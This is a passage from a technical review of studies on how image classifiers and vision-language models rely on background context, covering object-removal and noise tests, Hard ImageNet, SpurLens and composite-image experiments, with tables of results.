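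Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, trained a ResNet-18 on COCO, covered one class of object with grey boxes and counted how often the network's prediction for another class changed. Hiding the people changed the prediction for tennis racket in 63% of photographs that contained both. Some of those changes could be due to the grey boxes, but the network also detected a smaller share of rackets in unedited photographs without people (41.2%) than in those with people (86.6%).

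Because 99% of COCO's racket photographs include a person, Plumb and colleagues had to add images from the web to bring every group up to at least 30. With 30 photographs, the 41.2% has a standard error of about 9 points, which is small compared with the 45-point gap. The photographs without people may still differ in other ways. For example, a racket lying on a floor looks different from one in a player's hand.

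Plumb and colleagues tested about 2,700 pairs and found 29 in which removing one object changed the answer about the other at least 40% of the time. Some are unsurprising, such as fork and dining table, or frisbee and dog. Others show that co-occurrence is a poor guide to dependence:

| Class detected | Object removed | Photographs of the class with that object | All photographs with that object |
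|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis racket | person | 99% | 54% |
| Tie | person | 95% | 54% |
| Fork | dining table | 76% | 10% |
| Toothbrush | person | 54% | 54% |
| Tie | cat | 1% | 4% |

People are no more common in toothbrush photographs than in COCO as a whole, yet the toothbrush detector depended on them. Cats are rarer than usual in photographs of ties, and the network had learned to give a lower tie score when a cat was present. The violation test would not detect this, because removing the cat raises the tie score.

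A strong correlation doesn't guarantee dependence either. Plumb and colleagues also built small training sets for 13 pairs of objects and varied how often each pair appeared together. For 5 of the 13, accuracy barely fell on photographs where the partner was no longer informative, even when it had almost always been informative in training. Counting labels in the training data therefore can't replace testing the network.

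### Training on photographs with objects removed

Shetty and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the dependence. In the first, they removed a random object from training photographs, deleted its label and added the edited copies to the training data. In the second, they also penalised violations during training. The penalty is the amount by which the copy without the object outscores the lowest-scoring copy that has it, or zero if it doesn't outscore it. In the keyboard example, the penalty is 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15.

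UnRel, in the last column of the table, is a collection of real photographs of objects in unusual situations. Shetty and colleagues used 1,071 of the photographs, covering 29 COCO classes.

| Training | Strict violations | Averaged violations | Precision on COCO | Precision on COCO photographs with one object | Precision on UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 34% | 24% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
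| With random removal | 32% | 22% | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| With removal and penalty | 25% | 14% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

With the penalty, the strict violation rate fell from 95% to about 36% for mouse and from 58% to 28% for keyboard. But on real photographs the penalty helped less than random removal alone, even though random removal hardly changed the violation rates. When Shetty and colleagues trained only on photographs with at least two objects, the penalty did better instead, scoring 0.51 on UnRel against 0.49 for random removal and 0.46 for ordinary training. Differences of 0.02 are probably too small to rank the two methods. Both methods helped on unusual photographs in both comparisons, but by much less than one might expect from the fall in violations for mouse.

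Random removal also leaves much of the original incentive to rely on context, as Plumb and colleagues show with a made-up set of 200 photographs. A main object and its partner appear together in 90 photographs, each appears without the other in 10, and the remaining 90 have neither. The main object is therefore present in 90% of photographs with the partner and 10% of those without. Adding a copy of each photograph that contains either object, with one object removed at random, changes these figures to 62% and 33%, so the partner is a weaker clue but still a useful one.

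Plumb and colleagues instead chose how many edited photographs to add so that the partner's presence no longer predicted the main object's. In their full COCO experiment, average precision on a balanced mix of photographs with and without the partner rose from 46.2% to 47.3%. On UnRel, it rose from 38.9% to 41.3% for the affected classes. These gains are also modest, so the correlation between the two objects in the training set was not the only obstacle.

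### Traces of the missing object

The test assumes that removing an object leaves no trace of it in the photograph. But a keyboard's cable or shadow may extend beyond the outline, as may a monitor's reflection. If the remaining cable or shadow raises the keyboard score of the edited copy, the effect will look like dependence on context. The inpainting network may also fill the gap with something like a keyboard. Xiao and colleagues avoided learned inpainting because of this risk.

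Shetty and colleagues checked their editing by mirroring the shape of the hole and inpainting there, which left the context object in place. In their examples, the output hardly changed, but it changed a lot when they removed the object itself. They ran this check only on a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, and not on the classifier. The check addresses damage from inpainting in general, but it can't detect a leftover shadow, because the object is still there in the mirrored version.

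More recent studies try to avoid leaving traces of the removed object. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) enlarges the mask by 20% before removing an object with LaMa, a widely used inpainting network. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) excludes edits that still reveal the object, such as a street scene in which the red glare of a removed car's taillights remains. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which compares how people and models describe scenes, repeats its removals with a second, very different inpainting network. Its main result held, so it did not depend on artifacts specific to one network. But both networks used the same masks, so traces outside a mask could have survived both times.

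Training on edited photographs adds another problem. Whenever Shetty and colleagues removed a mouse, they also removed its label, so a mouse-sized smudge on a desk became a reliable sign that the label "mouse" was wrong. A network that learned this would violate the test less often without relying any less on keyboards. Some of the fall from 95% to 36% could be due to this, since the test photographs had the same kind of smudges. Plumb and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring accuracy only on unedited photographs. The UnRel results deserve more weight than the violation rates for the same reason.

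### Current models and inpainters

No one appears to have recalculated the violation rates with current classifiers and inpainters, so the figures for mouse, keyboard and zebra still describe one VGG-19 classifier from 2018. Scattered evidence suggests that the problem persists. *Correlative and Discriminative Label Grouping for Multi-Label Visual Prompt Tuning* (2025) shows a more recent classifier reporting a sink next to a toilet after the sink had been removed, though this is one picture chosen as an illustration. *HII-DPO* (2026) finds that vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, also name objects that are no longer in the scene.

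The closest systematic follow-up is *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026), with Schiele again among the authors. Instead of removing objects, they compared real COCO photographs in which a class appears with typical or atypical partners. To rank the partners, they used a measure of how much more often two classes appear together than chance would predict:

association = log[p(A and B) / (p(A) × p(B))] / −log p(A and B)

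If two classes each appear in 10% of photographs, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they appear together in 5%, the association is log 5 / log 20, or 0.54. Zero means no association, and 1 means the classes always appear together. For each class, Gairola and colleagues compared photographs containing partners from the top fifth of the ranking with those containing partners from the bottom fifth.

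Gairola and colleagues found lower scores with atypical partners in every model family they tested on these photographs. The gap ranged from 5.4 points for a large object detector to 11.0 for OpenCLIP, which was trained on about two billion image-text pairs. A ResNet-50 detector had a gap of 9.5 points. These are averages over classes, and the two sets of photographs may differ in more than the partners. When they ranked partners by their association in another photograph collection, the gaps shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points in the networks they rechecked, but none disappeared.

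They also generated artificial scenes in which they could choose the number of partners. DINOv3, a vision transformer that they fine-tuned on COCO, scored about the same on objects alone in typical and atypical settings (91.3 and 92.0). With four partners, it scored 88.6 if they were typical and 48.0 if they were atypical. Most of the loss in these scenes therefore came from unusual objects, not from the absence of the usual ones. A removal test can't detect this because it only takes objects away.

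Poor image quality is unlikely to explain the loss. On an earlier version of the scenes, people named the main object in 98.3% of pictures where it was alone and 97.3% of pictures where it appeared with objects that never accompany it in COCO's training photographs. DINOv3 named it in 98.0% and 67.0%, respectively.

Gairola and colleagues also tried a modern version of training on images with objects removed. They took COCO photographs containing exactly two classes, erased one class with LaMa and fine-tuned DINOv3 on the result. The gap in the artificial scenes narrowed only from 20.0 to 18.2 points, and the gap on real COCO photographs widened from 4.8 to 5.2. Overall accuracy fell slightly. They argue that erasing the other object teaches a network to recognise objects alone, which doesn't prepare it to recognise them in unusual combinations.

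Pasting extra objects into training photographs worked far better in the artificial scenes than on real photographs. One such method reduced the gap from 22.2 points to almost nothing in the artificial scenes, but only from 5.5 to 4.1 points on COCO photographs and from 7.9 to 7.8 on photographs from a different collection.

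## Fifteen ImageNet classes recognised mainly by their surroundings

The noise test behind RFS removes nothing from a photograph, so no gap has to be filled in. Moayeri and colleagues built RIVAL10 for this test, a collection of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten everyday classes: bird, car, cat, deer, dog, equine, frog, plane, ship and truck. Each class combines two ImageNet classes, so every bird is a goldfinch or a house finch, and every ship is an ocean liner or a container ship. Paid workers outlined the object in every photograph.

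The test set has about 530 photographs per class, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points. Many of the test photographs come from ImageNet's training set, so most of the networks had already been trained on them. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, to choose among the ten classes. All the networks then scored above 90% on clean photographs.

### From two accuracies to one number

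Moayeri and colleagues tested each photograph at seven strengths of noise. At each strength, they added noise to the object ten times and to the background ten times, drawing new random noise each time. At the highest strength, more than half of the values in a mid-grey area reach the upper or lower limit of the brightness scale, so little of the original content remains.

The denominator of RFS, 2 × min(ā, 1 − ā), is the largest possible gap between the two accuracies given their mean ā. Both accuracies are equally far from ā and must stay between 0 and 1, so neither can be farther from ā than the smaller of ā and 1 − ā. The gap between them is therefore at most twice that limit.

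In the earlier example, accuracies of 0.80 under background noise and 0.60 under foreground noise gave an RFS of +0.33. A class with accuracies of 0.70 under background noise and 0.85 under foreground noise has a mean of 0.775 and a largest possible gap of 0.45, so its RFS is −0.15/0.45, or −0.33. The score is negative because background noise lowers accuracy on this class more than foreground noise does.

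The formula also works for a single photograph if the network's probability for the correct class replaces accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues used this version to compare classes.

### Birds and ships

The paper gives results by class for five networks of about the same size. On photographs of ships and birds, the networks were often more sensitive to noise in the background than to noise on the object. One sentence in the paper lists cats instead of birds, probably by mistake, since a caption, a later passage and a follow-up paper all list birds. Heat maps of the regions that most influenced the networks highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs, branches and bird feeders for birds.

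The paper shows how the scores of individual photographs are distributed but doesn't give the RFS of each class, so it is hard to tell how much the classes differ. The result for birds comes from two kinds of small finch and may not hold for ostriches or flamingos.

A class of small objects could get a low RFS merely because its backgrounds receive more noise. The test adds equal noise to every pixel, so the larger region receives more in total. If the object covers a tenth of the picture, the background has nine times as many pixels, and its total noise, measured as the square root of the summed squares, is three times as large. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test with the same total noise on both regions, which reverses the bias because a small object then gets stronger noise on each pixel. In the paper's supplement, they report nearly the same trends, with slightly smaller differences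 between classes.

### Adversarial training increases sensitivity to backgrounds

RFS also varied by type of network and was lowest for ResNets with adversarial training, which learn from photographs with tiny alterations computed to cause errors. This surprised Moayeri and colleagues, because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to vulnerability to such alterations. The strength of the alterations during training made little difference to RFS.

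The next lowest was SimCLR, a ResNet-50 that learned without labels by matching altered copies of the same photograph. DeiT, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet with heavily altered photographs, had a much lower RFS than ViT, a similar transformer trained on a larger collection. The heavy alterations may be the reason, but the two also differ in training data. RFS rose with stronger noise in transformers but stayed about the same in ResNets.

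When Moayeri and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy, in line with their low RFS. After the researchers retrained each network's last layer on the grey-background photographs, only the transformers reached high accuracy, so the other networks' features for objects on grey no longer separated the classes well.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) offers an explanation for the effect of adversarial training. Suppose a simple model has to predict a quantity from two features that always agree in training, one core and one spurious. It can give the core feature a weight of 1, or give each feature a weight of 0.5. An attacker who can move the input by a distance ε can shift the first model's output by ε. Using the spurious feature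 makes the second model harder to attack, because the attacker has to divide that distance between two features and can shift the output by only √(0.5² + 0.5²) × ε, or about 0.71ε.

This advantage disappears if the attacker can move every feature by ε at once, because the shift is then ε for both models. It returns if the spurious feature varies more than the core one. If its values are twice as large, a weight of 0.5 on it alone gives the right prediction, and the attacker can shift the output by only 0.5ε. (The paper proves a more general result for linear models, and this is only the simplest case.)

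The paper also reports tests of twenty adversarially trained networks on five datasets, including RIVAL10, ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds. These networks were more sensitive to spurious features than ordinary ones, especially if their training had limited the attack's total distance from the original image. The theory is about linear models, so it offers a possible explanation for the result but does not prove that the same mechanism operates in a ResNet.

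### How the fifteen classes were found

An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was also the starting point for the best-known group of context-driven classes. An extension of *Salient ImageNet* took the five features that contributed most to each class's score in that network and asked workers whether each one responded to the object or to something else. They judged 4,370 of the 5,000 features to be core. In 342 classes, at least one feature was spurious, and in fifteen classes all five were:

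- dog sled, ski, hockey puck, volleyball, baseball player
- balance beam, horizontal bar, swimming cap, snorkel
- sunglasses, miniskirt, seat belt
- howler monkey, patio, space bar

If the 630 spurious features were spread over the classes at random, the expected number of classes with five would be 1,000 × 0.126⁵, or about 0.03. So spurious features cluster in certain classes. For dog sled, two of the five features responded to trees, two to dogs and one to dogs in snow.

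Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Hard ImageNet*, had workers outline the labelled object in all the photographs of these classes, 19,097 for training and 750 for validation. Five workers outlined each validation photograph, and a majority vote decided every pixel. With these outlines, Moayeri and colleagues could hide the object in three ways:

- paint the object's pixels grey, which leaves its outline visible
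- paint the whole box around the object grey
- cover the box with a neighbouring piece of background, repeated if necessary

These are similar to the silhouette, black box and tiled box in ImageNet-9. If a photograph shows several of the objects, each gets its own box, so more of the background remains.

### Labels that outlast the object

A small DeiT, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, still gave the original label to more than half of the photographs under each of the three methods. The rate was several times lower for the comparison photographs from RIVAL10. Four other pretrained networks, two CNNs (VGG-16 and DenseNet-161) and two transformers, showed the same contrast.

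| Network | Photographs | Intact | Object grey | Box grey | Box covered with background | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Hard ImageNet | 72% | 47% | 41% | 43% | −0.53 |
| VGG-16 | RIVAL10 | 77% | 7% | 3% | 3% | 0.80 |
| DenseNet-161 | Hard ImageNet | 58% | 37% | 30% | 30% | −0.26 |
| DenseNet-161 | RIVAL10 | 79% | 8% | 3% | 3% | 0.40 |
| ConViT | Hard ImageNet | 80% | 60% | 60% | 56% | −0.12 |
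| ConViT | RIVAL10 | 86% | 22% | 25% | 17% | 0.31 |
| Swin | Hard ImageNet | 81% | 61% | 60% | 59% | −0.01 |
| Swin | RIVAL10 | 87% | 30% | 25% | 19% | 0.44 |

With a grey box over the object, VGG-16 kept 58% of its accuracy on Hard ImageNet but only 4% on RIVAL10. The object's outline added at most 7 points here, compared with almost 22 in ImageNet-9, so it explains little of the remaining accuracy.

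A network couldn't score over 50% by giving every damaged photograph the same label, either. Each of the fifteen classes has 50 validation photographs, so that label would be right for at most one photograph in fifteen, or about 7%. To score over 50%, the network has to give different labels to different backgrounds.

But these are averages over fifteen classes, and the paper doesn't report removal rates for individual classes. An average just above 50% could come from seven classes near zero and eight near 100%. Such a split is unlikely, but the average alone doesn't show that all fifteen classes are still recognised when their objects are removed.

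Moayeri and colleagues also retrained the last layer of two networks to choose only among the fifteen classes. With a grey box over the object, the small DeiT got 80% right, down from 97% on intact photographs, and ResNet-50 got 69%, down from 94%. Having only fifteen options makes the task easier, so these figures look more dramatic than the others. An object hidden on a snowy slope is almost certainly a ski or a dog sled if the alternatives are items like a space bar or a patio.

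### More sensitive to the background than to the object

Removing the object shows that the surroundings are often enough for the classifier to assign the label. It doesn't show whether the object alone would also have been enough, which is the difference between classes A and C in the earlier table of invented classes. Testing that would require photographs with only the object, and Moayeri and colleagues report none for these classes.

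The noise test provides some indirect evidence. RFS was lower on Hard ImageNet than on RIVAL10 for both DeiT and ResNet-50, and often negative. In the versions retrained on the fifteen classes, it was −0.19 for DeiT and −0.18 for ResNet-50 at a moderate noise level, and −0.35 and −0.27 at twice that level. These negative values mean that noise over the background reduced these networks' accuracy more than noise over the object did.

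These four values come from equal noise on every pixel, which puts more total noise on the background when the object is small. Moayeri and colleagues also used equal total noise, which has the opposite bias, and RFS was still lower on Hard ImageNet in most comparisons. The exception was the retrained networks under weak noise, which had similar values on both collections. The way the noise was spread therefore doesn't fully explain the difference between the collections, but it does affect the exact size of a negative RFS.

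### Small objects away from the centre

The objects in Hard ImageNet cover much less of the picture than those in RIVAL10, and they are less often in the middle. Hockey pucks and swimming caps are small. Skis and space bars are long and thin, so a square photograph of one includes a lot of background. Snorkels and balance beams usually appear with something much larger, such as a swimmer or a gymnast.

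An object's position matters because standard test preprocessing shrinks the photograph and keeps only a central square. The crop never removed more than a quarter of an object in RIVAL10, but in Hard ImageNet it often removed far more, and sometimes the whole object. If the crop has cut off the puck, a network that predicts "hockey puck" must be using the rest of the scene, and painting the puck grey has no effect. Moayeri and colleagues don't say how many photographs this affects.

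Howler monkeys and baseball players are larger and closer to the centre than most of the other objects. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the surroundings of these two classes are unusually easy to recognise. Howler monkeys usually appear among dense leaves and branches, and baseball players on a field of uniform green grass and brown dirt. Patios also take up a lot of space, though not in the centre, and they often come with garden furniture that may be easier to detect than the patio itself. Since size can't explain the results for these three classes, their removal rates would help to test these conjectures.

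The finches in RIVAL10 are small, and birds had a low RFS, which fits the general pattern. A later section discusses whether size explains differences across all of ImageNet.

### Photographs with weak cues

Moayeri and colleagues also ranked the training photographs of each class by how strongly they activated the five spurious features. An ordinary ResNet-50 was much less accurate on the photographs at the bottom of the ranking, and they show examples for three classes:

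- **Ski:** the photographs at the top have snow and skiers.
- **Snorkel:** people and water are missing from those at the bottom.
- **Howler monkey:** trees are missing at the bottom, while the photographs at the top all look up at a monkey against branches and sky.

These photographs are unedited, so there is no grey box to affect the network's predictions, but they may differ in more than the cue. Skis without snow may be leaning against a wall or lying in a pile, which also makes them look unusual. For howler monkeys, the camera angle changes the appearance of both the animal and the background.

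### Did the selection produce the result?

The fifteen classes were chosen because one network relied on spurious features for them, so it would be no surprise if that network failed the tests. It was also adversarially trained, which tends to increase sensitivity to backgrounds. The removal and noise tests instead used ordinary networks with several different architectures. These networks showed the dependence too, and *Salient ImageNet*'s annotations can't have produced that result.

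The networks share their training photographs. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) found that spurious features discovered with an adversarially trained network also affected other ImageNet classifiers, and concluded that the training set is mainly responsible. If so, the first network is a reasonable guide to classes whose photographs contain strong cues, even for networks trained differently.

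This list doesn't identify the ImageNet classes that depend most on context, and Moayeri and colleagues don't claim it does. Workers judged only five features per class. A class with four spurious features and one core feature was left out, even if an ordinary network rarely uses the core one. Finding the most dependent classes requires running the same test on all 1,000.

The comparison with RIVAL10 is more open to criticism, because hiding a small object leaves more of the scene intact and adds less grey, so accuracy should fall less anyway. This probably explains part of the difference between 41% and 3% for VGG-16. Object size doesn't weaken the evidence that networks can recognise these classes from context, since a network that predicts "hockey puck" when the puck is hidden is using the context, whatever the puck's size. But a test of whether these classes have stronger contextual cues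 than others should compare them with classes whose objects are equally small.

The labels also differ in how hard they are to guess from the surroundings. RIVAL10's dogs are Labradors and golden retrievers, two of ImageNet's 120 dog breeds. A lawn with a grey box may suggest a dog but not its breed, and only the exact breed counts as right in the table above. No other ImageNet class is as close to ski as the golden retriever is to the Labrador. When Moayeri and colleagues retrained the networks on RIVAL10's broader classes, the difference from Hard ImageNet shrank, although some of that is because random guesses are more often right when there are fewer labels.

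The low rates for RIVAL10 are therefore a poor measure of how much a typical class depends on its context. The high rates for Hard ImageNet are meaningful without that comparison, because giving the right label out of 1,000 for 30% to 60% of photographs that lack the object is far above chance.

### Retraining the last layer

Since the selection was based on features, Moayeri and colleagues tried to change how the networks weigh them. They retrained only the last layer, in two ways. One added noise to the background during training and penalised sensitivity to it. The other used 100 photographs with strong cues and 100 with weak cues for each class.

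| Retraining of ResNet-50's last layer | Intact | Box grey | RFS, moderate noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 69.4% | −0.18 |
| Background noise and penalty | 92.9% | 69.1% | −0.08 |
| Balanced cues | 94.4% | 67.5% | −0.27 |
| Both | 91.3% | 63.6% | −0.23 |

The ResNet-50 results are mixed, although Moayeri and colleagues describe the methods as improving all their measures. Background noise brought RFS closer to zero but hardly changed how often the model still predicted the label with the object removed. Balanced cues made the model do this slightly less often but lowered RFS. Combining the methods reduced the rate of these predictions by almost 6 points, and accuracy on intact photographs fell by 3 points.

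For DeiT, background noise raised RFS from −0.19 to 0.02, yet the network still correctly labelled 79% of photographs with a grey box over the object. A network can therefore become less sensitive to background noise and still be able to classify a photograph by its background. The gains may be small partly because only the last layer changed. If the earlier layers extract few features of the space bar itself, new weights in the last layer can't add them.

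### The same classes in multimodal language models

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vision-language models depend on similar cues. GPT-4 lists 32 objects or background elements that often appear with the target, such as goggles with skis, and the list is then filtered. An object detector scores each photograph for each remaining cue. For the 50 photographs with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, the model under test answers three versions of a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a ski in the image. The gap is the difference in the share of "yes" answers between the two groups, and the paper reports the cue with the largest gap for each class.

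Across the Hard ImageNet classes, Llama 3.2 found the object in an average of 93.1% of photographs with the strongest cue and 78.1% of those without it. For Qwen3.5, a model from 2026, the averages were 98.0% and 88.2%.

Choosing the largest of many gaps exaggerates the effect. With 50 photographs on each side and accuracy near 90%, a gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so the largest of a dozen or more will be sizeable even if no cue matters. Hosseini and colleagues estimated this by taking the largest gap from 16 random orderings of the photographs:

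| Model | Largest gap with real cues | Largest gap with random orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 5.9 points | 5.3 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6 points | 9.1 points |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 13.2 points | 7.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 | 15.0 points | 8.5 points |

About 6 points remain unexplained for Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-1.6, and almost none for Qwen2-VL. The random figure is also slightly too low for a class if more than 16 of its cues passed the filters.

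Hosseini and colleagues then removed the target object, which made "yes" the wrong answer. These models divide a picture into patches, so the researchers could delete the patches containing the object before the model processed them, without painting anything grey. The table shows the strongest cue and its gap for each class in Llama 3.2, first with the object present and then with it deleted.

| Class | Object present | Object deleted |
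|---|---|---|
| Dog sled | snow, 22.0 | collar, 32.7 |
| Howler monkey | tree branch, 23.3 | banana, 2.7 |
| Seat belt | rearview mirror, 6.7 | headrest, 27.3 |
| Ski | chairlift, 4.0 | goggles, 62.7 |
| Sunglasses | water bottle, 5.3 | cap, 17.3 |
| Swimming cap | pool noodles, 12.0 | flotation device, 18.7 |
| Balance beam | leotard, 14.0 | playground, 38.0 |
| Horizontal bar | foam pit, 17.3 | scoreboard, 41.3 |
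| Patio | umbrella, 9.3 | cushion, 30.0 |
| Hockey puck | goalie stick, 12.0 | goalie stick, 18.0 |
| Miniskirt | grass, 28.7 | handbag, 8.0 |
| Space bar | printer, 29.3 | mouse pad, 40.7 |
| Volleyball | scoreboard, 9.3 | referee stand, 31.3 |
| Baseball player | batting gloves, 18.0 | umpire mask, 38.0 |
| Snorkel | sand, 13.3 | wetsuit, 20.7 |

The two columns correspond to the two questions about context, and some classes differ sharply between them. No cue made a convincing difference for skis while they were visible. After the skis were deleted, Llama 3.2 reported them 63 points more often in photographs with goggles than in those without, and Qwen2-VL 57 points more often. The pattern was reversed for howler monkeys. Llama 3.2 recognised visible monkeys much more often when there were tree branches, but no cue made it much more likely to report a deleted monkey. Such reports could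 still have been common. If nearly every photograph shows a forest, the model could report deleted monkeys equally often with and without bananas.

The second column has no random comparison. A gap of about 15 points could arise by chance from picking the largest of 16, so the values for sunglasses, swimming cap and hockey puck are weak evidence on their own. The gap for skis is far too large to be chance, but some of it may come from skis that were never deleted, since only one worker outlined most of the training photographs and could have missed a pair on a crowded slope. Goggles may also be a proxy for the whole scene, because a photograph that shows them usually shows a skier too.

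The gaps in the second column average 28 points, but the summary in *SpurLens* gives 11 points for the same model and the same kind of deletion. The summary probably uses cues chosen differently, so picking the largest gap would affect it less. Llama 3.2 reported the deleted object in 20% of photographs without the cues and 32% with them. On a completely black image, it did so 5% of the time.

Hosseini and colleagues added a warning about misleading cues to the question, but the gaps remained, even when the warning named the strongest cue. They also trained simple classifiers on the output of Qwen2-VL's image-processing part, without the language model, and found an average gap of 8 points. Some of the dependence therefore arises in the image-processing part. But the class-by-class gaps had a correlation of only 0.25 with those in the full model, which is indistinguishable from zero with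 fifteen classes, so the experiment doesn't explain why one class has a larger gap than another.

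## Hiding the object in all thousand ImageNet classes

Moayeri and colleagues identified their fifteen classes from workers' judgements of five features per class. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested all 1,000 classes directly by painting the object out of ImageNet's validation photographs and checking whether a network still gave the object's label.

Fatima and colleagues turned the box around each labelled object into a mask using Segment Anything, a program that outlines whatever is inside a given box. They widened the masks by several pixels to catch the objects' edges and used LaMa, the inpainting network mentioned earlier, to fill in the masked areas. They then ran ConvNeXt-Base, a modern CNN, on the resulting images and calculated its background-only accuracy for each class.

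They name classes at both ends of the ranking:

- high accuracy without the object: snorkel, bobsled, maypole, potter's wheel, gondola, bearskin, volleyball, basketball, canoe, geyser, yellow lady's slipper
- low accuracy without the object: bluetick, box turtle, Chihuahua, Japanese spaniel, Maltese dog, Shih-Tzu, Blenheim spaniel, papillon, Rhodesian ridgeback, basset

A bearskin is the tall fur hat of some guards regiments, a yellow lady's slipper is an orchid, and a bluetick is a hound. Fatima and colleagues describe the first group as ten classes but list eleven. They don't give an accuracy for any of the 21 classes, so it is unclear how far apart the two groups are, or whether these are exactly the highest and lowest classes.

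### Dogs at one end, thin objects at the other

Nine of the ten classes at the object end are dog breeds, and as with the Labradors in RIVAL10, the surroundings seldom indicate the breed. Background-only accuracy therefore depends on how finely ImageNet divides a kind of object into classes, as well as on what the network has learned about the object's surroundings. Low background-only accuracy for blueticks doesn't show that the network would recognise one on a blank background, because it may need both the dog and its surroundings, as it does with the object in class D in the earlier table of invented classes.

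For the classes that seem to depend most on context, some of the object may have remained after editing. When Fatima and colleagues later cut out objects to paste them elsewhere, they used whole boxes because Segment Anything's outlines were inaccurate for some small and thin objects. But the removal test relied on outlines from the same program, including for thin objects such as snorkels and maypoles. Widening a mask corrects an outline that is slightly off, but doesn't help if the program has traced the swimmer's face instead of the snorkel.

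Objects without a box stay in the picture, which Fatima and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. To check the boxes, they compared them with boxes drawn by Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects by name. The overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) averaged 0.87, and they conclude that few objects were left in. But the overlap was below 0.8 in 139 classes, and they don't say whether canoe or yellow lady's slipper is among them. A low overlap can also mean that one of the boxes was loosely drawn, so it doesn't show how many objects were missed.

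### Size, position and background

Fatima and colleagues also scored each class for object size (the average share of the picture that its boxes cover) and for how close the boxes are to the centre. Toyshop has the highest score on both. Balance beam has the smallest objects, and volleyball has the least centred ones. Classes with small objects far from the centre tended to have higher accuracy after removal, but the correlations were weak. Some correlation would be expected even if all classes had equally informative surroundings, because hiding a small object leaves more of the scene intact, as with Hard ImageNet.

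To vary object size and position independently, the researchers made composite pictures called Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. They cut out the contents of each box, shrank them to a square of one of three sizes, and pasted the square into the centre or top right corner of a background. The background was either the object's original photograph, inpainted to remove the object, or a random inpainted one. Each accuracy in the table is an average over all 1,000 classes.

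| Network | Object's share of the picture | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 6% | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 14% | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 25% | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 6% | 45.8% | 36.7% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 14% | 62.2% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 24.2% |
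| ResNet-50 | 25% | 72.4% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% |

The two networks scored 85.9% and 80.2% on intact photographs. The object's position made the least difference, at most about 10 points. Background mattered much more, especially for small objects. With a centred object on a random background, ConvNeXt-Base lost 12 points when the object covered a quarter of the picture and 39 points when it covered a sixteenth.

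This fits a classifier that adds up evidence from object cells and context cells. In a grid of 7 by 7 cells, the largest pasted objects cover an area of about twelve cells and the smallest about three. With the smallest objects, the background fills the other 46 cells, so weak evidence from each can add up to more than the evidence from the object. Shrinking an object also removes detail, which would make it harder to recognise on any background, but that alone wouldn't widen the gap between the two kinds of background.

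The gap combines the loss of helpful surroundings with the harm from misleading ones. Fatima and colleagues did not test objects on a plain background, which could have separated the two effects. Because they pasted whole boxes, each object also kept a little of its original surroundings, so the table may understate the effect of a complete change of scene.

#### Dogs on volleyball courts

A second version placed objects from the ten classes at the object end of the ranking on backgrounds from the context end. A Chihuahua, for example, might appear where a volleyball used to be. With the largest objects in the corner, ConvNeXt-Base scored 79.8% on the objects' own backgrounds and 17.0% on the new ones. The corresponding score for all classes fell from 76.5% to 60.9% on random backgrounds.

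At this size, the network's accuracy for the dogs on their own backgrounds was slightly above the average for all classes, so the size of the pasted object doesn't explain the 63-point fall. The backgrounds are the likely reason, but Fatima and colleagues don't report how these ten classes did on ordinary random backgrounds. Breeds of dog look very alike, and any unfamiliar scene might be enough to make the network confuse two of them. If a background also contained a canoe without a box, the network could have named the canoe instead of the dog.

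#### Training on the composites

Training on more varied pictures did not solve the problem. A ResNet-50 trained with cropping, blending and other heavy alterations scored 80.3% on intact photographs, compared with 76.1% for one trained without them. But on large objects placed in the corner of a random background, it scored 36.4%, while the one trained without the alterations scored 46.6%.

Training on the composites worked far better. Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of composites of every size, position and background. Its accuracy on the smallest objects in the corner of a random background rose from 6.8% to 54.5%. For the largest objects in the corner, the accuracy gap between their own backgrounds and random ones fell from almost 15 points to less than 2. They tested the network on composites of the same kind and report no results for unedited photographs.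 Xiao and colleagues' network, trained on random backgrounds, had lost almost 13 points on unedited photographs.

### One score map per class

Inpainting shows whether the surroundings are enough for a label, but not which part of the picture is responsible. Karjauv reads this off the network's own calculation, using the fact mentioned at the start that a class's score is the same whether the network applies the weights before or after averaging the cells. Written out for N cells, with h_i as the list of features in cell i, w as the class's weights and b as a constant that the network learns for the class, the score is

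w · (h_1 + … + h_N)/N + b = [(w · h_1 + b) + … + (w · h_N + b)]/N

The two sides are equal because multiplying by fixed weights and adding can be done in either order. The separate cell scores on the right form a map for that class when laid out on the grid.

An invented network has a 2 by 2 grid of cells and two features, one that responds to round orange shapes and one that responds to wooden floors. Its weights on these features are (2, 1) for basketball and (3, −1) for the fruit orange. Both constants are zero. The ball is in the top left cell.

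| Cell | Round and orange | Wooden floor | Basketball score | Orange score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
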